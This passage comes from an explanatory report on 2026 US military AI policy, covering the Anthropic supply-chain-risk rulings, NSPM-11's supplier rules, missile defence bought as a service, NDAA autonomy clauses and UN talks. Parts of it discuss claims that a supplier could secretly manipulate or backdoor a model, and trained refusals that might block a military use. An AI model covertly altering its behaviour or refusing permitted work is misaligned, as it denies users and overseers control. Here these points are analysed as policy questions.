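Anthropic accepted in a public statement that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Michael would presumably reply that a contractual ban on autonomous weapons is itself a limit on military decisions. On this point, they disagree more about which decisions a seller may attach conditions to than about the facts.

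### Two courts and two definitions of supply risk

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording, saying "we are very close here". No deal followed, and on 9 March Anthropic filed separate cases in California and Washington.

The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It relied instead on a loss of trust in the company. Lin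 noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. The majority held that the act covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account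 of the opinion.

Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair description of how updates work, but every company that trains models has the same power over its next version, including those that replaced Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during oral argument in May, a description that would also fit a competitor's model.

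In the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, that risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the "any lawful use" term. Its agreement would have given the Pentagon some evidence of the company's intentions but no technical protection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the act alongside words such as "sabotage", and took it to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the defense secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

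The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

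Meanwhile, the Pentagon removed Claude more slowly than planned because so many systems contained it, including Maven. The Pentagon had set a 180-day deadline in early March. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

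The government therefore needed about seven months to replace one company's model, even though the installed copies kept working in the meantime and Amodei had offered to help with the move. This is probably better evidence of the Pentagon's dependence than anything in Michael's memorandum. Users can also lose an AI system by removing it themselves, so a plan for losing a supplier has to cover that case too.

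### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Michael said that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had all agreed to "all lawful use", although some still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work. According to Anthropic's account of the February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised the company's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

For missile defence, a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" leaves few limits beyond the law of war and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the defense secretary can rewrite. A company that agrees to the term has in effect accepted future versions of the directive as well as the current one. It could not use the contract to object if the Pentagon later used the company's model for fully automatic interception.

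OpenAI's agreement also included a "safety layer", according to a leaked message that Amodei sent to his staff on 27 February. He dismissed the layer as "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his company, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

Whether such a layer exists would matter more than Michael's opinion of it. If it can block requests and OpenAI controls its settings, OpenAI could have more technical power over a military user than Anthropic had through Claude Gov, despite agreeing to a more permissive contract. If the Pentagon controls the settings, or the layer only records requests, OpenAI would have less. Michael's remarks don't quote any of these contracts, so they can't show whether Google or xAI kept a similar safeguard. Before connecting any of the three companies' models to a command network,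 officials would need to know who can change the model's filters as well as which uses the contract allows.

### The White House's rule for suppliers

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military AI, made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. The agencies must ensure that no company or adversary has the "capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

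The wording leaves it unclear whether government approval could excuse only a modification or all of these actions. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) extends the approval exception to all of them, referring to companies that disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". On that reading, a supplier could shut down a model for repairs if officials agreed first. On the stricter reading, the government would be barred from relying on any system that a company is able to shut down.

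Agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid and penalize a shutdown by the company, but it can't make one impossible. The company can still shut down a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic, however, could not access an installed copy of Claude Gov, even though its contract contained limits. To remove a company's ability to switch off a system, the government has to control the computers, the model file and the approval of updates.

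The rule is harder to apply to trained refusals. If a supplier delivers a model that declines certain requests and the Pentagon approves it after testing, the supplier has not modified it without approval. But testers may have missed a refusal that later prevents the model's use. The testing required by the memorandum should catch some of these refusals, but the memorandum does not specify who is responsible for one that nobody found.

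The White House also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers subcontractors. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. A single refusal to sign new terms would not obviously count as a repeated pattern, but openly insisting on the same restriction in every negotiation might, even if the company had never interfered with a working system.

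Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs, but must report each exception to two White House officials within 30 days. These exceptions allow for the risk that cutting off a supplier could disable a system, just as the supplier's own withdrawal could. If one company's model were labelling tracks for Golden Dome, ending its contract without a tested replacement would leave the crews without those labels.

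The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use", so an agency could perhaps accept a written restriction under it, provided the supplier had no technical means of enforcing the restriction. The Pentagon's January order would still rule out such a restriction in Pentagon contracts.

### Buying interception as a service

Companies could hold even more power over Golden Dome if they owned the interceptors as well as the software. CSIS's *The Golden Dome as a Service* considers this possibility in response to 2025 reports that a consortium wanted to sell part of the shield by subscription. In the arrangement it describes, a company would detect and track hostile missiles and provide interceptors in orbit, and a government employee would decide when to fire.

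American law reserves "inherently governmental" functions, including directing military action, for federal employees. CSIS found no clear legal or regulatory barrier to buying space-based missile defence as a service, as long as the government keeps the launch decision. The military already buys satellite communications and reconnaissance this way, and contractors may use deadly force in self-defence or in some security work.

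CSIS argues that companies would build the system faster and keep improving it. SpaceX announced its Starlink internet network in 2015 and had nearly 8,000 satellites in orbit by mid-2025. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency, founded in 2019, had 27 satellites in orbit by then and had expected to have about 170 by October 2025. The comparison favours SpaceX partly because Starlink has millions of potential private customers. CSIS acknowledges that interceptors have no private customers, although allied governments might subscribe.

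If one company supplied the track, the identification and the recommendation as well as the interceptors, each of the four powers that make up final control would be limited:

| Ability | What the government employee could do |
|---|---|
| Authorise | Approve shots, but only at missiles that the company detected and presented, and only while its service was running |
| Refuse | Withhold approval, but judge the danger mainly from the company's evidence |
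| Stop | Cancel a shot in flight, if the company had built an abort command and the link worked |
| Change | Ask the company to alter its software, and perhaps pay for the change |

Refusal is the only one of these that the employee could always do alone. But the company's screen might, for example, label track 14 a hostile missile and give the employee 30 seconds to decide. Most people would probably approve firing, because they would have no separate evidence that the track might be a space rocket, and a mistaken refusal could lead to a city being destroyed. The arrangement would satisfy a rule that a federal employee must decide to fire, but it would not amount to final control.

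Having a company employee select each missile to intercept might also reduce the scrutiny the weapon received, because the interceptors would then be semi-autonomous and exempt from the two senior reviews. The company would still have made most of the judgments that led to the shot.

A fixed subscription price could also leave the employee with less time to decide. Decision time requires extra interceptors, so the company would save a great deal by designing for a shorter decision. The contract would therefore have to specify the minimum number of seconds the employee gets and who pays for the extra interceptors.

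The government could keep more control by renting only part of the service. CSIS notes that a company might sell the sensors, the interceptors or both. If the military rented only interceptors and tracked missiles with its own satellites, its employee would have tracking data that did not come from the seller. The company could still fail to launch when told to, but it could not decide which missiles the employee saw. If the military instead rented the sensors and used its own interceptors, it would need an independent source to check the tracks. The United States already operates missile-warning satellites that could do some of this checking.

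A service that a company both owns and operates is also hard to reconcile with NSPM-11, which came out a year after the subscription reports. The company would necessarily be able to switch off its own interceptors. If it also sold the service to allies, two governments might need the same interceptor at the same moment, and the company's software might have to choose between them.

Golden Dome already depends on private companies for some essential steps. The military buys all its space launches from companies as a service, so the interceptors would reach orbit only on commercial rockets. The nine companies building the command network may also share a single supplier for some necessary part, and the programme has not published a list showing which parts have a substitute.

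### Ways to depend less on one supplier

The simplest remedy is to have more than one supplier. NSPM-11 gave agencies until 3 October 2026 to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. A second supplier can help during a raid only if the military has already tested its model and connected it to the same radars and displays. Otherwise the crew would face a delay like the seven months it took to replace Claude. Keeping a second model ready means testing both models after every significant change, which would be a lot of work for a Pentagon testing office that has lost half its staff.

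If all the suppliers refused a use because they judged it too dangerous, the government would have no ready substitute. Officials might see this as a collective veto, but it could also be a useful warning, since competitors have little commercial reason to turn down the same contract.

Open-weight models, whose makers publish the internal numbers, let the government keep a copy that no company can withdraw. Government engineers can also retrain that copy to remove unwanted refusals. Anthropic could not shut down an installed copy of Claude Gov either, so the main advantage of an open model is the right to alter it and use it without the maker's conditions, if the licence allows this. The government would still depend on someone for a better version, so the appeals court's point about AI "trapped in amber" applies to open models too.

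The government could also build its own AI. NSPM-11 permits this where commercial products don't meet security or mission needs, and calls for a plan to provide secure computing centres and an AI test range. Matching the best general-purpose models would be very expensive. A narrower model that only distinguishes warheads from decoys is more realistic, especially as the military holds much of the relevant radar data. Contractors would probably do part of the work, so the government would need to own the code, the training data and the finished model, and employ people who could retrain it.

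Contract clauses are cheaper and could cover all these arrangements. For a model that labels tracks, the Pentagon could require:

- a copy of the model on government-controlled computers
- approval of every update, with the right to keep the previous version
- disclosure of known refusals and filters
- a long notice period before the supplier withdraws support

The first two would give the government practical control over a working system. The others depend on the supplier's honesty and on courts, which cannot restore a recommendation within the 20 seconds an officer may have.

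A broader objection is that contracts are a poor place to make policy on the use of force. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Officials answer to voters, unlike a company's managers. Michael's complaint about exceptions is more practical. A list of permitted uses negotiated in one year is unlikely to fit the weapons of the next 20.

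The same objection applies to "any lawful use". That clause removes a supplier's limits on the use of force where legislators have set few of their own, and it is also negotiated out of public view. If each company negotiated separate terms, whether software could fire without approval might depend on which company won the contract. The Pentagon could make the rule uniform by imposing one term on every company, but it would then be writing the rule for its own conduct.

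A contract should record what the supplier knows about the limits of its product. The maker of an interceptor can state the speeds and temperatures at which it has tested the weapon, so that a commander who goes beyond them does so knowingly. An AI company could similarly state that it has not shown its model to be reliable at choosing targets unaided, and the contract could require government tests before anyone used it that way. The company's statement would be a warning, and the government would still decide how to use the model.

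This would address much of Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons, which rested largely on Claude's reliability. It would address less of the company's case on mass surveillance, where Amodei's main concern was that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. A more reliable model would not fix the law, and a contract with one company would not stop the Pentagon from buying the same capability from another.

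## What Congress, other governments and the United Nations would require

A limit in one company's contract no longer applies once the Pentagon changes supplier, and the defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. A statute would be harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Other governments have their own standards, and diplomats at the United Nations have tried for years to agree on a common one.

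### The Senate committee's clauses

The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". To make those phrases more definite, the draft would require the features listed in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Most of the text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also used large parts of a bill by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot.

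The clauses are general, so the second and third columns below are an interpretation:

| Clause | An interception system such as Patriot | Software that only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by operators | The crew can follow each engagement, even in automatic mode | Someone watches the recommendations and can question them |
| Means to intervene or terminate | A halt command that works, including for interceptors in orbit | A way to withdraw a recommendation or disconnect the software |
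| Manual fallback | The crew can identify targets and authorise shots when automated functions fail | Staff can rank tracks or choose targets themselves |
| Monitoring data | The screen shows the state of sensors, links and identification equipment | The screen shows the age of the data and the version of the model |
| Records of target selection | A log of the track, the criteria and the mode when the weapon fired | A log of the options, their scores and the one the officer chose |
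| Incident repository | Reports of mistaken shots, false tracks and near misses | Reports of bad recommendations, including those an officer caught |

The first two clauses could be weak for the fastest weapons. In Kelly's bill in the U.S. Congress, they apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If the committee kept those qualifiers, a contractor could design an orbiting interceptor to start toward an enemy missile 15 seconds after its launch, then argue that supervision is inappropriate for that design. A design choice made by the contractor and the Pentagon would then exempt the weapon from the requirement.

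Kelly's bill would require a manual fallback when an enemy jams or deceives the automated system. On a Patriot battery, the crew could switch to semi-automatic mode and approve each shot. Nobody can steer an interceptor by hand towards a missile in its boost phase, so the fallback in that case could only be manual authorisation, and jamming might cut the link that carries it. A manual fallback also requires crews to keep their skills, and the Army found after 2003 that those of some Patriot crews had declined. Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, added a separate provision that would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

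Record-keeping would be the biggest change for advisory software. In Patriot's older automation, the "logic" of a target selection is the rule that the track satisfied, but the nearest equivalent for a learned model is a saved copy of the model and its inputs.

The repository would collect near misses as well as accidents, which matters because accidents are rare. If an operator receives 10 false alarms and catches eight, those eight might currently go unrecorded outside the battery, although they are most of the evidence about how the software fails. Units would have to report near misses honestly, and a commander may not want a list of the times the battery nearly shot down a friendly aircraft. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from an advocacy group, Rocco welcomes the repository and also mentions a requirement that the Pentagon review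 and verify different AI models.

These clauses probably cover more advisory software than Directive 3000.09 does. Liang describes them as covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons, and Kelly's wording refers to an "artificial intelligence capability" alongside weapon systems. Golden Dome's command network could therefore need logs and monitoring data even if it only recommended shots. But the termination clause doesn't fit such software well, because Kelly wrote it about the use of force "by the weapon system".

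The draft would also turn the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so that no defense secretary could abolish it by issuing a new directive. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the systems work against "adaptive adversaries". According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, after Hegseth had already halved its staff. The same draft would remove another check by repealing a requirement for the Government Accountability Office to review missile defense purchases, according to the contents list of U.S. Congress' *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

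The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its proposed ban on lethal force is also mild. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would forbid AI or autonomous technology from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could claim to have met that test, like the directive's, by setting a battery's rules in advance.

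### The House version and the final bill

The House Armed Services Committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon than the Senate draft. It would order the department to update its policy on autonomous systems and AI while considering many of the same issues. The Pentagon could consider keeping records of target selection and decide against it, whereas the Senate draft would require those records until Congress changed the law. Section titles published by the House committee also include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying new AI models rapidly.

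Three House members proposed a stricter rule with an exception for missile defence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced in July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Oversight alone would satisfy this requirement, so a person would not have to approve each shot.

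For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. If Maven proposed a hidden missile launcher as a target, for example, an analyst might have to find it in the original images. A second AI model trained on similar data, which could share the first model's weaknesses, would not count.

The bill exempts missile defence systems. If that wording covers everything such a system does, the exemption is broader than the directive's, which depends on what the weapon is defending and how urgent the attack is. Patriot, for example, is a missile defence system that also shoots at aircraft, so the bill's exemption might have covered the shot that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003.

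The annual defence bill moved slowly. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 in a closed session on 10 June, and a vote on the rules for debate failed in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to move their bill towards debate, but the motion needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) could compare it only with the Senate committee's version.

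The House committee released the final version of the bill, agreed with the Senate's negotiators, on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that it runs to 4,110 pages and that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government funded. Neither chamber had passed the final version when Smith wrote. Smith's first account of the text covers space programmes and does not mention the clauses on autonomy, so those clauses are best treated as a committee's proposals.

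Smith reports that the final bill requires an independent estimate of the lifetime cost of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors. The defense secretary must make sure they meet affordability controls, and cannot award a contract for full-rate production until the armed services committees have received certain information. These conditions are sensible for an expensive programme, but they add to the pressure to buy fewer interceptors and leave less time for a human decision. Congress could counter that by setting a minimum decision time along with the limit on cost.

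The contents list in the final text of U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also lists a section on the availability of the testing office's annual reports. The office had taken its public reports offline in August.

Congress had already started on the less contentious parts. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that the fiscal 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI.

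### The stricter rule for nuclear weapons

American policy calls for "appropriate" human judgment in most uses of force, but it is much stricter about launching nuclear weapons, which only the president can order. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

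Those commitments are fairly weak in law. A new administration can drop its predecessor's posture review, the understanding with China is not a treaty, and the 2025 act states a policy without prohibiting anything. The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. Unlike the draft's rule on lethal force, its nuclear ban has no exception for cases with "appropriate" human judgment.

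The ban is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision to launch, while the promise also covered actions critical to "informing" that decision. The Senate draft would probably allow an AI system used to warn the president that an attack was under way, because the system would not be making the launch decision.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a separate ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which the committee left out. Suppose software like Maven detects that a mobile launcher returns to the same shed every night, and planners add the shed to a list of nuclear targets. The Senate draft would permit this because a person would still order any launch, but a ban on AI in targeting might prohibit it.

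There is a good argument for the wider ban, because a president with minutes to choose among prepared plans cannot check the targets in them. But under the ban, planners would have to ignore some of the best intelligence on mobile launchers or keep a second set prepared without AI. The second set could be older and less accurate, so the ban might not make nuclear plans safer.

### One warning, two decisions

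Missile warning data makes it harder to draw a line between missile defense and nuclear decisions. The satellites that detect a launch provide data for interceptors, and the same detection may give the president's advisers their first sign of a nuclear attack. A model that labels a track "hostile ICBM" for Golden Dome could therefore influence a nuclear decision even if it is not connected to a nuclear weapon.

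The two decisions need very different levels of confidence. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, H the harm from acting on a false alarm and L the harm from failing to act on a real one. Acting causes less expected harm when (1 − p) × H is smaller than p × L, which means that:

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose letting a missile through is 99 times as bad as firing an interceptor at nothing. The defenders should then fire whenever p is above 1 / 100, or 1%. Now suppose nuclear retaliation against an imaginary attack is 99 times as bad as waiting during a real one. Retaliation would then make sense only when p is above 99 / 100, or 99%. These ratios are invented, and some questions about retaliation can't be settled with a ratio, but any reasonable choice would leave a large gap between the two thresholds.

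The danger comes from passing on a label without its probability. If engineers set the threshold for "hostile ICBM" at 1% for interception, an officer in the nuclear chain of command who saw only the label might think it was nearly certain. Automatic interception could make this worse, because the officer might treat the firing of interceptors as confirmation of the attack, even though the label and the firing came from the same track.

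In a similar case in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm. He did so partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, a consideration the report did not include.

A rule addressing this problem would have to cover the flow of data as well as the launch order. It could require the network to send nuclear commanders the original sensor data and the estimated probability, and require a second warning that had not passed through the same model. These requirements conflict somewhat with General Guetlein's wish for a seamless network. A deliberate gap between interception and nuclear command may be worth having, even if it causes some delay, because commanders have more time for a nuclear decision than for a boost-phase interception.

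### How other governments would judge the same shot

If a missile is approaching a warship too fast for anyone to approve each interceptor, Directive 3000.09 allows the crew to use an automatic mode without senior review of the weapon, as long as an operator can stop it.

British policy has much the same effect, though its wording differs. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits. The document says that protecting a ship from hypersonic weapons, for example, may require a defence that opens fire faster than a human could react. Under this policy, a captain who chose the area, period and kind of target beforehand would therefore count as controlling the shot. According to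 The Cove, a British rulebook from November 2024 uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight".

The British formula is a little clearer than the American one because it states that control can come from settings made in advance. But it is no more exact about how much control is enough, and neither standard gives a number of seconds or a maximum raid size.

Australia does not yet have its own operational standard. Its March 2026 policy on military AI requires lawful use, adherence to values and proportionate controls. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, argues that the policy does not tell a commander what to do with an AI tool's recommendation when there are 90 seconds to accept it. The article says that, in practice, Australians serving alongside allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the tool. It describes a hypothetical officer who has to ask the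 unit's lawyer, during those 90 seconds, whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

The same could happen to any country that joined an American interception network. Its officers might formally keep the power to fire while an American company's software set the threshold for recommending that they fire at a track. The Cove suggests that Australia publish a table of the standards for each combination of task, tempo and AI role, and repeat the legal review of advisory software when the supplier retrains or replaces the model.

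Several European governments want firmer limits even though they use automated air defences. In 2022 Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, which all operate Patriot, joined Finland, France and Norway in a proposal to the UN talks. It would have states outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. Automatic fire at a missile approaching a ship would be regulated, not banned, because a captain has authorised it and can stop it, so these countries could keep the automatic modes they rely on.

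In September 2025, 42 states said at the UN talks that they favoured "meaningful human control". The phrase sounds stricter than "appropriate human judgment", and its supporters generally want binding rules. But the British document also uses the phrase and applies it to weapons that fire without approval for each shot, so the wording alone does not show whether a government would permit the interception.

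### What happened at the UN in 2026

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Experts from the member states met in Geneva in September 2026 to finish a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The text was not binding but could have become the basis for a treaty.

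The text changed a great deal in the last 15 hours. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats led the deletions. Before the changes, the draft required states to do the following:

- operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner
- take ethical considerations into account when using them
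- have a person review military targets selected by AI before attacking them

All three provisions were removed. The United States and Russia each sent about 10 legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the rewriting. One source called it "a death of a thousand cuts". The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so this account gives only one side.

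The need for speed could explain an objection to human review. The clause would rule out automatic fire at a ballistic missile if it required a person to look at each target, but it would have changed little for Patriot if a commander could review a class of targets in advance. Yu's article does not give the exact wording, so it is unclear which version the clause required.

The United States probably wanted "predictable and reliable" deleted so that it could keep such standards under its own control. Speed cannot explain the deletion, because testing a weapon beforehand takes no time during an attack. Three months before the deletion, the White House had required in NSPM-11 that military AI be reliable, and the Post noted that the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's directive. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that Washington pushes for voluntary guidelines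 when it wants to preserve a military advantage.

The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November for a review conference (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*), where they had to decide whether to move towards a treaty. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reported the day after the conference ended that it had produced no binding rules. Governments had by then been discussing the subject at the UN for 13 years, according to *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026).

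Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by vote, without consensus. States used that route for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state joined it, and the United States and Russia could likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons if they opposed it.

### Weapons aimed at objects

Most proposals restrict weapons that fire at missiles less than weapons that target people. The House bill exempts missile defence by name, and Directive 3000.09 exempts many defensive weapons from senior review if they fire only on equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would allow others within limits, such as using them only against objects that are military by nature, for a limited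 time and where no civilians are present.

An incoming warhead easily meets the first of those limits. The last is hard to meet when a battery is defending a city, because debris from an interception falls on whoever is below. A rule that separates objects from people would not have protected the Tornado's crew either, because the software had classified their aircraft as a missile.

The Senate draft handles this better in one respect, because Liang's list of required features has no exemption for weapons aimed at objects. The draft's ban concerns lethal force, which arguably doesn't include shooting at an unmanned missile. But if the final law kept the required features and added no exemption, even an interception system that fired only at missiles would need records and monitoring data. These would help investigators if the system fired at a jet it had mistaken for a missile.

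### Whether the rules should bind

The main argument for binding rules is that governments can easily change the present ones, such as the directive that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite. If a safeguard were in a statute, legislators would have to vote in public to remove it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* makes this kind of argument for acting through the defence bill. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that the United States could be legally exposed if an autonomous system killed civilians and no human had clearly made the decision.

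Supporters can also answer the objection that missile defence needs speed by pointing out that nearly every serious proposal allows automatic fire at incoming missiles. A country could therefore accept limits on weapons that target people without giving up its missile defences. A treaty would also limit the weapons that other countries build, which no American directive can do.

The strongest argument against requiring human approval is that compliance would be hard to verify. A Patriot battery looks the same from outside in automatic and semi-automatic mode, and a soldier can switch between them. Inspectors who found a person at every console could not tell whether people would still be approving launches the next day. A government that obeyed the rule would let more missiles through in a large raid than one that secretly ignored it, and nobody could prove the violation. Opponents also argue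 that the law of war already covers every weapon, and that a legal definition of "autonomous" written in 2026 may exempt a dangerous system or forbid one that would have saved a city.

These objections are strongest against a rule that a person must approve each shot, and much weaker against the Senate committee's requirements for testing, logs and incident reports, which would not delay an officer during an attack. Congress can check whether the Pentagon has kept its records without a foreign government's cooperation, but it needs staff with the clearance and expertise to read them, and committee chairmen who are interested in the findings.
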